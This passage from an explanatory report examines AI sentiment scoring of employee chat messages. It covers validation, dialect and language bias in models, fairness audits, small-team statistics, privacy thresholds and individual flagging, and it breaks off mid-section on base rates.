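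The pass mark should also include a within-person correlation, perhaps 0.4, because the question is about change. A single employee's correlation will be too uncertain to use, since with 24 weeks of data a result of 0.4 could plausibly be anything from 0 to 0.7. The researcher should instead subtract each person's own averages from their scores and answers, then calculate one correlation across everybody. The researcher should also report how many people the scores didn't work at all for, including those who always gave the same answer or hardly wrote anything.

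The firm can use the same data to check whether the scores rank people correctly, but a single department usually has too few teams to test team averages. To test those, the firm would need volunteers from most of its 100 teams, with enough in each team for their average to represent the whole team.

The researcher tests a second department in case the tool has only learnt how support staff write. If the researcher adjusts the scores to fit the survey in customer support, they should apply the same adjustment in finance without refitting it. Finance staff probably write less about angry customers and more about month-end deadlines, so a large drop in accuracy there would be a reason not to use the scores across the company.

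No analysis can fully correct the bias that comes from relying on volunteers. People who distrust their employer are likely to decline, and their messages may differ most from their feelings. A result based on 80% of support staff is a fair guide to the department, but one based on 20% mostly describes people who didn't mind being scored.

If the scores pass in both departments, the firm has reason to use them for the question it tested, as long as the model and prompt stay the same. It would still need separate evidence before using them to single out individuals, because scores can correlate usefully with reported feelings across hundreds of people and still be wrong about many of them.

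## Whether the scores are equally accurate for different groups

A tool can pass that trial across a whole department and still be less accurate for some of the people in it. If the software scores one group's ordinary way of writing as angry, then every month the teams where that group works will look unhappier than they are, and scoring more messages won't correct the error.

The software sometimes scores text wrongly because of dialect. *Towards a Deep Multi-layered Dialectal Language Analysis* (2022) gives the example "I had a long ass day", which would get a lower score because of the word "ass". A reader who knows African American English would understand that the word often only adds emphasis.

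Groups also differ in how openly they express a feeling. American workers may take a Japanese colleague's "maybe" for agreement or overlook indirect criticism, according to *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025). Suppose a Tokyo team words its complaints so mildly that even Japanese readers would call most of them neutral. Software that also labels them neutral has made no error, but the firm still can't compare that team's score with a Chicago team's.

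None of the experiments below scored messages between employees. Most used tweets or invented texts, so they are better evidence that unequal errors exist than of how large those errors would be in a company's chat.

### Dialect

*Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016) warned that sentiment analysis might mischaracterise the opinions of dialect speakers. Language models haven't solved the problem. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 20 invented messages that expressed frustration or confrontation. Each was written in both standard American English and African American English, a variety with its own consistent grammar. All 19 models labelled the dialect versions angry more often, by an average of 15 percentage points, though the gap was statistically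 significant for only nine. On a separate set of self-introductions, the models judged the dialect versions professional in tone 77 percentage points less often. A firm should therefore avoid asking a model whether messages sound professional.

Törnberg's experiment shows that the models treated the two versions differently, but not which label was wrong, because the messages were meant to sound frustrated. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) used a better standard for judging which labels were correct. It collected labels for 875 tweets from Los Angeles, and only African American speakers of the dialect decided the labels for tweets with many dialect features. Among tweets that contained no anger, SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, found anger in 25% of those in standard English and 60% of those in dialect. GPT-4o mini made this mistake less often overall,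 but 2.8 times as often on dialect as on standard English. It also missed joy four times as often on dialect. The tweets date from 2010 to 2014, and only one or two people labelled each dialect tweet, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

The largest test, in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), used 17,479 tweets in African American English. A language model rewrote each tweet in standard English and then translated the rewrite back into dialect. Six downloadable models labelled all three versions. Where a model gave both dialect versions the same label, it sometimes gave the standard English version a different one. This happened for 13% of those tweets with Gemma 3, the best model, and 48% with Llama 3.1, the worst.

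Gemma's 13% is clearer evidence of a dialect effect than Llama's 48%. The published figures imply that Gemma gave the two dialect versions the same label about 97% of the time, so it was sensitive to dialect but not to much else. Llama gave them the same label only about half the time, so much of its 48% probably reflects general unreliability.

The paper also includes labels from a classifier trained on tweets, which rated the original tweets more negatively on average than the standard rewrites. It labelled 19% of the originals positive and 48% negative, compared with 25% and 47% of the rewrites. With positive counted as +1 and negative as −1, the average rises from −0.29 to −0.21 when the dialect is removed. That rise is about half the size of the dip on the support team's chart. Some of it may come from the rewriting, if it made a few tweets sound more cheerful.

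Correcting people's spelling before scoring probably wouldn't fix this. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) compared dialect with standard German in which about half the words had been garbled. The models were more biased against the dialect on every trait except friendliness. Newer models aren't necessarily fairer. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) tested associations rather than sentiment. It found that the link between Dutch street slang and the names of people from migrant backgrounds was strongest in larger and newer models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1.

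People often switch to more standard English at work, so the accuracy gaps may be smaller in office chat than on Twitter. If so, they would be largest in the informal channels where employees write most freely.

### Names and other group markers

The classic test uses the Equity Evaluation Corpus, which Kiritchenko and Mohammad published in 2018. It compares the scores for template sentences that differ only in a name or a word such as "he" or "she", so any difference is a sign of bias, as *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) explains. *No LLM is Free From Bias* (2025) repeated the test on small language models and found no simple pattern. One model rated the anger in sentences with "angry" at 30 for men and 36 for women, but rated men slightly higher in sentences with "furious". Another gave men and women almost identical scores for both words.

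Names had much smaller effects than dialect in Törnberg's study. The models rated people with Black-associated names as aggressive about one percentage point more often than people with white-associated names, and people with Arab names as angry about two percentage points less often. A firm can avoid most of this problem by removing names before scoring, but removing dialect would mean rewriting what people said.

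Tests like these need a baseline, because models also change their answers when nothing important has changed. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, switched the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased a sentence instead, it changed 14.1%. Switching gender changed about as many answers as ordinary rewording, so the 14.9% figure does not by itself show gender bias. Using the same kind of baseline, they found a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from biographies.

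A firm can write its own pairs of test sentences, such as "As a mother of two, I can't keep doing late shifts" and the same sentence with "father". It should also score a paraphrase of each sentence that keeps the parent's gender the same. *BTC-SAM* (2025) describes how to use a language model to generate many such pairs. The pairs require no personal data, but they show only how a word such as "mother" affects the score, not how accurately the software scores what mothers write.

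### Languages and countries

An international firm's offices may get different scores only because they write in different languages. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) applied one sentiment tool to chatbots' answers about brands in eight languages. The tool labelled 591 of 1,620 English answers negative (36%), but only 77 of 11,313 answers in the other seven languages (0.7%). The English answers may have been more critical, or the tool, which was trained on tweets, may not have handled every language well. Separating the two explanations would require people to label answers in each language.

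*Cross-Lingual Sentiment Misalignment* (2026) avoided that uncertainty by using Bengali and English sentences with the same meaning. The four multilingual classifiers sometimes labelled an English sentence negative and its Bengali equivalent positive. They also did worse on formal Bengali than on colloquial Bengali, which matters at work because official emails and reports tend to be formal. Large language models have similar gaps in other judgement tasks. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that the models' judgements in Arabic and Telugu matched their English ones less well than their judgements in European languages did. Translating everything into English first isn't a safe fix, because machine translation can lose meaning across cultures. Feuerriegel and colleagues point out that only a bilingual reader is likely to notice the loss.

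For employees who write in English as a second language, the evidence is indirect. *Native Design Bias* (2024) collected over 12,000 prompts and found that models were less accurate for non-native writers, including on classification tasks. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) tested 34 newer models on 190,911 versions of writing requests. The least fluent requests got clearly worse answers, but spelling mistakes didn't carry over into the answers. Current models can probably handle typos in a chat message. The greater risk may be that a writer doesn't know the usual softening phrases, and a model mistakes "Send me the file today" for irritation.

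The best comparison across countries used descriptions of emotional events that students had written in the 1990s, along with the emotion each writer reported. Turdubaeva and Lee (2026), in *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution*, gave six models 350 events from each of 15 countries, all in English. GPT-4o identified the reported emotion for 80% of events from Austria and Malawi, 73% from the US and 62% from China. Accuracy was lower for Sweden (69%) than for Malawi, so the models weren't simply better at Western writing. Telling GPT-4o to answer as a Chinese person raised its accuracy on Chinese events only to 67%. Most of the Chinese events were probably harder because of how people had described them, what the translation had lost, or what the model didn't know about Chinese life, but the study can't separate these causes.

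### Gender, disability, neurodivergence and age

*It's How You Ask* (2026) cites research that found men and women differ somewhat in how they write workplace email. Of the studies discussed here, it comes closest to workplace text, because it used real requests that people had sent to a chatbot for work. Adding features more common in women's writing changed the length, complexity and formality of the chatbot's answers. The study didn't test sentiment scores, so it doesn't show that models misread women's moods.

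In other experiments, researchers told a model whose feelings to imagine. Models in *From Anger to Joy* (2025) attributed more anger to men and more sadness and fear to women. Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, asked Llama 3.1 405B to name the emotion in invented scenarios from the point of view of different people. When it answered as a physically disabled person, it labelled 26.5% of the emotions "frustration". These experiments test for stereotypes and don't measure how accurately models read messages by disabled people. They are still a good reason for a firm not to put an employee's profile in the prompt, even if it seems like helpful context.

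There is less evidence about neurodivergent employees, such as autistic people. Someone who writes "This plan is wrong. Step 4 fails." may be stating a fact clearly, but a model could score it as hostile. *I Hadn't Thought About That* (2025) describes earlier research in which AI tools judged autistic people by non-autistic people's standards, mostly from speech or behaviour. Few researchers have described how autistic adults write, as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes, so it isn't known how often models misclassify their messages.

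Researchers have hardly tested accuracy across age groups either. Feuerriegel and colleagues note that young people may give existing words new meanings. A model may also take exaggeration literally. In *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025), GPT-4o labelled "I'm really hungry" neutral but "I'm really starving" negative. If a firm's younger staff write that they are "literally dying" over minor problems, their team's score may be lower as a result.

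### How unequal errors change the dashboard

Suppose 20% of the messages from each of two groups are truly negative, meaning that a careful reader who knows how the group writes would call them negative. The share of negative messages on the dashboard then depends on the software's sensitivity (how many of these it flags) and specificity (how many of the others it leaves unflagged):

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

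The software has a sensitivity of 80% for both groups, but it more often mistakes group B's ordinary messages for complaints.

| Per 1,000 messages | Group A (specificity 90%) | Group B (specificity 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Truly negative | 200 | 200 |
| Truly negative and labelled negative | 160 | 160 |
| Not negative but labelled negative | 80 of 800 | 160 of 800 |
| Negative share on the dashboard | 24% | 32% |

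Group B looks a third more negative than group A, although there is no difference between them. If the firm knows the error rates, it can rearrange the formula to recover the true share:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For group A, this gives (0.24 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.14 ÷ 0.70 = 20%. For group B, it gives 0.12 ÷ 0.60, which is also 20%.

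The correction depends on how accurately the firm has estimated the error rates. Suppose it had estimated group B's specificity from 25 messages that weren't negative, of which the software classified 20 correctly. The estimate is 80%, but the true figure could plausibly be between 61% and 91%. The corrected share would be about 32% if the specificity were 91%, but an impossible −17% if it were 61%. With 400 such messages instead of 25, the corrected share would still range from about 14% to 25%, even if the firm knew the sensitivity exactly.

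The error rates also have to come from the same kind of text and the same version of the software. Even then, the correction fixes only the group's total and doesn't show which of the 320 messages the software got wrong.

### Auditing the scores

The dashboard alone can't show whether a gap is real. If the specificity were 90% for both groups, the same 24% and 32% would mean that group B really was more negative, with a true share of 31%. A fairness audit therefore has to measure each group's errors separately.

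About 500 randomly chosen messages per group is a reasonable start. If 20% are negative, the sample has 100 negative messages and 400 others. A measured sensitivity of 80% would then have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 71% to 87%, and a specificity of 80% would have one of 76% to 84%. The messages should come from many people, since 500 messages from five employees would mostly measure the software's accuracy for those five. Any extra messages that the firm picked because of the software's labels will distort the error rates unless the firm leaves them out or weights them.

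The labellers need to know the group's dialect or language. When labelling joy, anger and disgust, the better models in Dorn and colleagues' study agreed more with people who didn't speak the dialect than with people who did. If a firm used only outsiders as labellers, it could therefore think the software was accurate when it was making the same mistakes as the labellers. The same may apply to neurodivergent staff. *Beyond Keywords* (2025) tested whether models could recognise prejudice against autistic people, and found that the models matched biased labelling more closely than they matched the views of autistic people.

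The audit should report sensitivity and specificity for each group, with confidence intervals, and the size of the difference between groups. Overlapping intervals don't prove that the software is equally accurate for all groups, because a small sample can easily hide a gap of ten percentage points.

Some fairness audits instead check demographic parity, which means comparing how often each group gets a favourable result. That is the wrong target here because groups may differ in how they feel. If the night shift is unhappier because its rota is worse, a tool adjusted to give every shift the same score would hide the problem.

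To check whether groups express dissatisfaction differently, the firm can compare each group's messages with its answers to an anonymous survey. Suppose two offices report the same satisfaction, but bilingual readers find 8% of one office's messages negative and 20% of the other's. The most likely explanation is that one office complains more openly, although people in different countries may also use survey scales differently. Better software won't remove that gap, so the firm should compare each office's scores with its own earlier scores. Even then, unequal error rates distort the size of a change. In the earlier example of groups A and B, a ten-point rise in truly negative messages would appear as a rise of seven points for group A and six for group B.

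When the audit finds misreadings, the firm can add examples of the dialect to the prompt or try another model, then repeat the test on new messages. Changing the prompt may not be enough. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* found that prompts reduced the bias less than adjusting the model's internal activity, which requires a downloadable model. After that adjustment, at least 14% of the labels still differed between the dialect and standard versions.

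### Sensitive data and small groups

To calculate error rates by race, disability or neurodivergence, someone has to know which employees belong to each group. Many employees would reasonably object to their employer keeping that information with their messages, and the law may restrict its collection. An outside auditor can instead ask volunteers to state their group and provide some messages, then give the firm only the totals, although volunteers may not be typical. The firm can more easily check for differences by office, working language and shift, because it usually has that information already.

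Guesses about people's groups based on their writing would often be wrong, because not all African Americans speak African American English and not everyone who speaks it is African American. Even correct guesses can do harm. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* describes researchers who trained software to identify autistic people from their tweets, but later deleted the models and data, partly because the people who wrote the tweets hadn't explicitly consented.

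Small groups are difficult to assess even with everyone's consent. If the invented firm has six deaf employees, a published error rate for them could reveal who they are and would be too uncertain to use. The firm could combine several months of messages, but these would still come from only six people. Employers that use the same model and prompt could pool their counts. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes a similar approach, in which auditors share totals instead of individual records. Pooling works only if the messages are similar, since a hospital's jargon may cause different errors from a bank's.

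If the firm can't get enough cases, it can still use paired sentences and ask members of the group to review invented examples. It should then describe the tool as untested for that group, and use a direct survey or a conversation to learn how those employees feel about their work.

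## Reading a change in a team's average

The support team's average has dropped from +0.20 to +0.05, and the head of department still has to decide whether to act. Even if the labels are accurate, the drop may not mean that morale has fallen. A small team's average varies even when nothing about the work has changed, and a drop too big to be chance can still have causes other than morale.

### From messages to a team figure

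The simplest method is to average the scores of all messages. *Identifying the Mood of a Software Development Team by Analyzing Text-Based Communication* (2020) describes a tool that converts its sentiment labels to +1, 0 or −1 and can average them across everything a team sent on a given day. The researchers tried it on 1,947 messages that one software team wrote between February and July 2019, or about 16 per working day. With so few messages, one person who sends many negative ones can determine the day's score.

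Averaging each person's messages first, and then averaging those scores across the team, prevents this. Suppose seven members of a team of eight post 10 messages each, averaging +0.20, and the eighth posts 130, averaging −0.10. The average message scores almost zero, but the average person scores +0.16. Zero is a fair description of the channel, where most of the messages are the eighth person's, but a poor one of the team, because seven of its eight members sound content.

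*My Team Will Go On* (2020), a study of chat in groups of three to eight people, first calculated each member's scores and then took the group's mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum. The spread is useful because an average of +0.10 can come from eight people who all score about +0.10, or from four at +0.50 and four at −0.30. Showing the minimum on a dashboard is riskier because it is one person's score.

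According to *Write‐in comments in employee surveys*, about 40% of respondents left comments, and most of the comments were negative. Dissatisfied employees were more likely to comment and wrote more when they did. Software that scores every sentence and averages the results will give their longer comments more weight. Averaging each person's sentences first removes the effect of length, but dissatisfied employees will still be overrepresented because they are more likely to comment.

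The drawback is that a person who wrote one message counts as much as the person who wrote 130, and one message is weak evidence of how anyone feels. A firm might include only people who wrote at least five messages in the month. It should then report how many people it left out, because some of them may have gone quiet for a reason.

### Why 400 messages can be weak evidence

If eight people post 50 messages each, the dashboard has 400 scores to average. Messages from one person tend to resemble each other, so a person's fiftieth message adds much less information about the team's average than their first. The intraclass correlation measures this resemblance. It is 0 if two messages from the same person are no more alike than messages from two different people, and 1 if each person's messages all have the same score.

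Medical researchers have the same problem when they study patients grouped by clinic. HealthKnowledge's *Clustered data* gives the usual correction, called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (messages per person − 1) × intraclass correlation

If eight people each send 50 messages and the intraclass correlation is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7. The 400 messages then provide about as much information as 25 messages from 25 different people (400 / 15.7 ≈ 25).

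| People | Messages each | Total messages | Worth about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 80 | 22 independent messages |
| 8 | 50 | 400 | 25 |
| 8 | 500 | 4,000 | 27 |
| 16 | 25 | 400 | 49 |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 211 |

Collecting ten times as many messages from the same eight people makes a team's average hardly any more precise. Spreading 400 messages over twice as many people makes them nearly twice as informative. *The intracluster correlation coefficient in cluster randomisation* gives a formula for the variance of group averages that explains this. Applied to chat, the formula has one part for differences between people and another for differences between one person's messages. Collecting more messages from the same people shrinks only the second part.

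The 0.3 is invented, and a firm would have to estimate its own figure. At 0.1, the 400 messages would give about as much information as 68 independent messages. A vendor that advertises billions of messages may still have very little evidence about a team of eight.

### How far an average moves by chance

If people's monthly averages have a standard deviation of 0.4 on the scale from −1 to +1, the average of eight people has a standard error (its typical random error) of 0.4 ÷ √8 = 0.14. A change involves two months, each with its own error, so its standard error is 0.14 × √2 = 0.20. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 0.39. With no underlying change, the team's average would move by less than 0.39 in 95% of comparisons, but often by a substantial fraction of that. For a group of 100 people, the margin is 0.11.

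This calculation treats the two months as independent, as if eight different people had written in April. Most of the writers are usually the same, and a naturally curt writer is curt in both months. The analyst can subtract each person's March average from their April average, which cancels out much of the difference in style between people. If people's averages in the two months correlate at 0.7, the margin of error shrinks by nearly half.

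| People | 95% margin, independent months | 95% margin, same people in both months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| 30 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

If eight people wrote the support team's messages, the team's drop of 0.15 is smaller than either margin. The drop was also between weekly averages, which are probably noisier because each person has written less. Even if the analyst followed the same people, a drop of 0.15 would exceed the margin only in a team of about 17 or more. The chart gives the head of department little reason to move a deadline or speak to the team's manager.

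The software scored everything the team wrote, not just a sample, so the drop is a fact about the tone of that week's messages. But the head of department wants to know whether something at work has changed, and eight people's tone will vary even when nothing has, for example because one has a cold and another is moving house.

The margins also don't account for labelling errors. If the firm corrects its totals for these errors, the correction adds further uncertainty.

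### A hundred teams at once

Suppose the dashboard flags drops, and a team where nothing has changed has a 5% chance of being flagged each month. With 100 such teams, the firm should expect five false alarms a month, or 60 a year. If the teams vary independently, the chance of a month with no false alarms is less than 1%. A manager who looks for an explanation for each alarm will usually find one, because most teams have had some trouble lately.

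Real drops are hard to tell apart from chance ones. Suppose each team has eight regular writers and the analyst follows the same people, so the dashboard flags any drop of more than about 0.18. (This threshold is a little below the 0.21 in the table because the dashboard flags only drops.) If ten of the 100 teams have a real drop of 0.15 in one month, the dashboard will flag about four of them, along with four or five of the other 90. Roughly half of the flags are then false, and about six of the ten real drops are missed.

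A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real drops. With a false-alarm rate of 0.05% per team, the firm would get one false alarm every 20 months, but the dashboard would flag only drops of more than 0.36 and would catch about 3% of the real drops of 0.15. The firm could instead wait for a second low month before reacting. False alarms would then fall to about one every four months if the two months' errors were independent. In practice they would be somewhat more frequent, because both months are compared with the same baseline. Waiting would also delay the firm's response by a month and cause it to miss more real drops.

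Larger groups give clearer results but less detail. A drop of 0.15 across a department of 100 would stand out easily, but if a single team of eight dropped by that much, the department's average would fall by only about 0.01.

False alarms can also make a useless response look effective. A team whose score was unusually low by chance will probably score higher next month, whatever anyone does. If the firm sends a coach to its five lowest teams every month, most of their scores will rise even if the coaching has no effect. The firm can test whether the coach helps by sending the coach to a random half of the flagged teams straight away and comparing them with the teams that have to wait.

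### Other reasons for a real drop

Staff turnover can lower a team's average even while everyone who stays becomes happier. Suppose a team of eight averages +0.20, and its two most cheerful writers, both at +0.60, leave. Two newcomers who write neutrally replace them, and the six who stayed rise from about +0.07 to +0.10. The team's average still falls to about +0.08.

Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues (2016), in *Averaging Gone Wrong*, found the same pattern in more than a billion Reddit comments from 2007 to 2014. The average comment got shorter over time, but within each group of users who joined in the same year, comments got longer after an initial drop. Later joiners wrote shorter comments, and their growing numbers pulled the overall average down. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox, and *Computational Social Scientist Beware* (2017) recommends routinely testing behavioural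 data for it.

Barbosa and colleagues also found that average posting rose with the time since users joined because the less active users left early, while individual users hardly increased their activity. An employer that tracks only the staff who stay has to watch for a similar effect, since the people who resigned may have been the unhappiest. It should report the earlier scores of those who resigned as a group, if there are enough of them.

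Automatic messages can create a trend that doesn't reflect anyone's mood. For example, anger appeared to rise in American pager messages over the course of 11 September 2001, but Pury (2011), in *Automation Can Lead to Confounds in Text Analysis*, found that 5,974 of the 16,624 anger words were in nearly identical requests to reboot a computer, all sent to one pager. These requests began late in the morning and reached 552 an hour by mid-afternoon, as other traffic was declining. Excluding them reduced the correlation between time of day and anger from 0.84 to 0.20.

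In the corrected data, angry words were still about twice as common after the first attack as before it, but they didn't keep rising through the day. Pury found the error by accident. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *On 9/11, Americans may not have been as angry as you thought*, she was looking for signs of courage and had opened the messages in a spreadsheet, where she could see them line by line. The original researchers had used a program that reported only totals. A current language model could still label thousands of "payment failed" alerts negative if nobody told it to ignore them.

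Product outages can distort a team's average in several ways at once. Alerts multiply, staff write "it's dead again" about a server, and someone opens a new channel for the emergency. Suppose 30 of the support team's 120 messages that week came from such a channel and averaged −0.40. The other 90 would then average +0.20, the same as usual, so the new channel would account for the whole drop to +0.05.

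Seasonal work affects a team's average at about the same time each year. Accountants probably sound more negative at the end of the financial year, and shop staff in December. An update to the scoring model can also lower every team's average overnight.

A firm can check for these causes in the following order, starting with the ones that are quickest to rule out.

1. Score the anchor set of old messages again. If its average has moved, the software has changed, and the firm should sort that out before looking at any team.
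2. Recalculate the change using only people who wrote in both periods. List separately how many joined, left or went quiet.
3. Recalculate it using only channels that existed in both periods.
4. Remove messages from bots, then sort the rest alphabetically so that repeated ones appear together, and remove those too.
5. Compare the change with the same month last year, and with this month's change in teams that do similar work.
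6. Ask someone outside the team's management to read about 50 of the negative messages, with the names removed, and sort them by subject, such as customers, software, workload or pay.

The analyst should choose these steps in advance, because someone who tries enough ways of dividing the data will eventually find one that makes an unwelcome drop disappear. Each step also leaves fewer people or messages, which widens the margin of error. A drop can therefore lose statistical significance without having been explained, so it's better to check whether it has changed size. If a drop of 0.15 is still 0.14 without the new channel, it didn't come from that channel.

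An event that innocently explains a negative tone may also lower morale. An outage, for example, fills the chat with negative words about servers, but it can also make people work through the weekend. If the tone recovers once the servers are fixed, the outage probably did no lasting harm. If the tone is still low three weeks later, the head of department has a reason to ask the team about weekend work.

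### What a small group's average gives away

Employers often promise that managers will see only averages, so the software usually hides results for very small groups. Microsoft's *Manage Viva Glint confidentiality thresholds*, a guide to its survey software, gives a default minimum of five respondents for ratings and ten for comments. Its *Customize Viva Insights privacy settings* sets a minimum of five for the tool that analyses how staff work together. The polling company Gallup hides results for groups with fewer than four respondents, and its *Are there times when I won’t receive a report* states that sentiment analysis requires more respondents.

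These minimums protect privacy but don't improve accuracy. With five people, a change in the average has to be about 0.27 to exceed the 95% margin, even when the analyst follows the same people. A firm therefore needs a second, higher minimum for showing that a team's score has changed.

Viva Glint and its competitor Culture Amp both base their minimums for showing comments on how many people answered the survey, not how many commented. If ten people answer and only one comments, the software can show the comment, and colleagues may recognise who wrote it. For chat scores, a firm should count the people who wrote messages during the period rather than everyone on the team.

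Subtraction can reveal one person's score even when every group shown meets the minimum size. Suppose the minimum is five, and a manager sees that eight people average 0.10, then filters out the only part-timer and sees that the remaining seven average 0.20. The eight scores total 0.80 and the seven total 1.40, so the part-timer scored 0.80 − 1.40 = −0.60. Ellis gives a similar example in *Confidentiality Protections in Reporting*, a Culture Amp guide, in which a company of eight scores 85% and its seven technical staff score 90%, so the one person in the legal team must have scored 50%.

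The usual remedy is to hide a second group's results too, so that subtraction no longer isolates anyone's answers. Culture Amp's "basic" setting does this when a group has a single respondent, and its "strong" setting does it when any group is below the minimum. This can hide many other people's results. In one of Ellis's examples, a single non-binary employee answers, and the software hides the women's results as well. In an example from Microsoft, the software protects one person's answer by hiding the score of another team with 350 respondents. Looser settings would show that team's score but make the one person's answer easier to work out.

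Merging small groups avoids some of these blanks. Qualtrics' *Confidentiality Overview (EX)* describes a feature that combines subgroups below the minimum, and a setting for how much two groups must differ in size. A four-person team that is merged this way gets no score of its own, and the merged score may cover groups that have only their small size in common.

Rounding the team's average loses less useful information. If the dashboard showed only one decimal place, the manager in the example could work out only that the part-timer scored between −1 and +0.15, instead of exactly −0.60. The firm would lose very little, because a change of less than 0.1 in a team of eight could easily be due to chance. Rounding to two decimal places gives almost no protection, because the manager could still narrow the score to between −0.68 and −0.52.

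A stronger method, differential privacy, adds random noise to each published figure. "Small groups in the data of any sort tend to stand out more," Gary Howarth of the US standards agency NIST said when it published guidelines on the method in 2025, so they may need more noise. One person on a team of eight can change the average by up to 0.25, if their score moves from −1 to +1. Under a common version of the method, no single person's score can change the probability of any published result by more than a factor of about 2.7. For a team of eight, this requires noise with a standard deviation of about 0.35, more than twice the average's own standard error of 0.14. For 100 people, it requires only 0.03. Publishing a new figure every month weakens the protection unless the firm adds more noise.

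Microsoft's *Differential privacy*, which covers an older version of its workplace software, promises that no manager can conclude anything specific about an individual "with confidence". A firm given such a promise should ask how much noise the software adds to the score for a team of eight. Very little noise gives weak protection, but enough to protect individuals would probably make the score useless. The simplest safeguard may be to publish scores for one fixed set of groups, with no filters, though managers then can't compare, say, part-time and full-time staff.

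### Whether to ask or keep watching

The experts Green interviewed in October 2026 disagree about what employers should do once the software shows a drop. Keyia Burton of Gartner and Robin Erickson of The Conference Board want employers to ask employees why, because passive data can't show the reason. Burton added that part of the benefit comes from "the asking in and of itself". Anna Tavis of New York University expects passive data to replace much surveying, and predicts that managers will go into check-ins with something like a dashboard of the whole team.

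Burton and Erickson are right about a score, but their claim goes too far if it also covers the messages themselves. If a dozen people write that weekend releases are wearing them out, a manager can use a language model to find that reason without a survey. This finds only the reasons people were willing to write where a manager might read them, and some problems never come up in chat. For example, staff are unlikely to complain about a promotion rule they don't know exists. Erickson mentioned a Conference Board study in which few workers believed that their employer considered AI skills in promotions, while HR leaders gave different answers.

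Tavis's complaint about noise in surveys also applies to chat averages, because a team of eight is small however the employer measures sentiment. Her forecast would be more convincing if chat scores predicted resignations, performance or other outcomes that surveys failed to predict, but there is little evidence that they do so for teams.

*Chat activity is a better predictor than chat sentiment* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and Claes, 2020) studied one Finnish team of eight developers over 200 working days. The number of chat messages a developer sent in a day explained 33% of the variation in how many code changes that person submitted. Adding several measures of sentiment raised this to 37%, and for lines of code from 27% to 30%. The developers used the chat overwhelmingly to discuss the project, so the message count may mostly have measured how busy they were. Emoticons for sadness, confusion or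 surprise were also associated with more code changes, which is some evidence against treating negative messages as a warning about output.

Kuutila and colleagues used only translated word lists, so their sentiment measures might have done better with newer software. But they had no survey to compare the scores with, and they predicted individuals' daily output, not the success of teams.

For whole companies, there is better evidence that employees' words can contain information that their star ratings don't. *Tone at the bottom* (2022) used what employees wrote about their firms to predict corporate misconduct. Its text measures improved predictions on new data even after the researchers accounted for the firms' Glassdoor ratings, past violations, size and press coverage. They were also associated with later whistleblower complaints. However, the researchers designed the measures to detect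 misconduct risk, so the result doesn't show that a general sentiment score would do the same, or that either kind of measure would work for a team of eight.

For now, asking employees is the better next step, but it has limits too. *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns* (Tamme et al., 2026) reports a field study at a global consulting firm where employees filled in a short survey and then discussed the same subjects with an AI voice interviewer. In 20% to 41% of 44 sessions, depending on what counted as a favourable rating, an employee rated a subject favourably and then raised a substantial concern about it. These ratings weren't necessarily dishonest, since a person can be broadly satisfied and still have a serious complaint, but an employer that relied only on the survey would have missed those concerns. Even in the interviews, people softened their criticism and avoided blaming anyone.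 How guarded they were depended on whether they saw the process as legitimate.

The conversation should therefore start with an open question that doesn't assume the software is right. "What has made your work harder or easier this month?" is better than "Why has morale dropped?", which invites people to explain a drop that may not have happened. If the firm already suspects a cause, such as the release schedule, it should also ask about that directly, since Speer and colleagues found that comments are easier to score accurately when they address the attitude being measured. Someone other than the team's manager should ask, in case the manager is the problem. Employees should be able to answer anonymously, and nobody should quote their chat messages back to them.

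What happens afterwards matters at least as much. In *Following Up on Employee Surveys*, Huebner and Zacher (2021) reviewed research on managers who discuss survey results with their teams, agree on actions and carry them out. Many organisations stop once they have the answers. The evidence that these further steps work is mixed. One earlier review of ten studies concluded that feeding results back can improve attitudes, while another, of four studies, did not find it better than other ways of improving an organisation. Huebner and Zacher advise giving managers enough support and resources to make changes. Erickson's first rule is not to ask about anything the employer isn't willing to change. Many employers seem to break it. In Qualtrics research that Green cites, only 48% of employees without management roles had seen positive changes from their feedback, four percentage points fewer than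 in 2025.

The firm can also use these conversations to test its alarms. Each month it could pick five flagged teams and five others at random, and have someone who doesn't know which are which ask all ten the same questions. After six months it would have 30 conversations with flagged teams and 30 with others. If teams describe a new problem in 18 of the first group and 16 of the second, the alarms are little better than choosing teams at random.

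## Flagging individuals and automating decisions about them

Some tools score each employee's messages or activity and flag people who seem likely to resign or burn out, or who seem to be bullying others. An error in one of these scores falls on a single employee instead of being spread over a team, as it would be in a team average. How a manager should treat a flag depends largely on how often such flags are right, which is usually less often than the advertised accuracy suggests.

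### What a flag is worth

Suppose 50 of the invented firm's 1,000 employees will resign within a year, and the firm buys a tool with 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The tool flags 35 of the 50 people who will leave, but also 95 of the 950 who will stay, so 35 of its 130 flags (27%) are correct.

That 27% is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the condition. The vendor could truthfully advertise the tool as 89% accurate, because it classifies 890 of the 1,000 employees correctly.

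The value depends heavily on the base rate:

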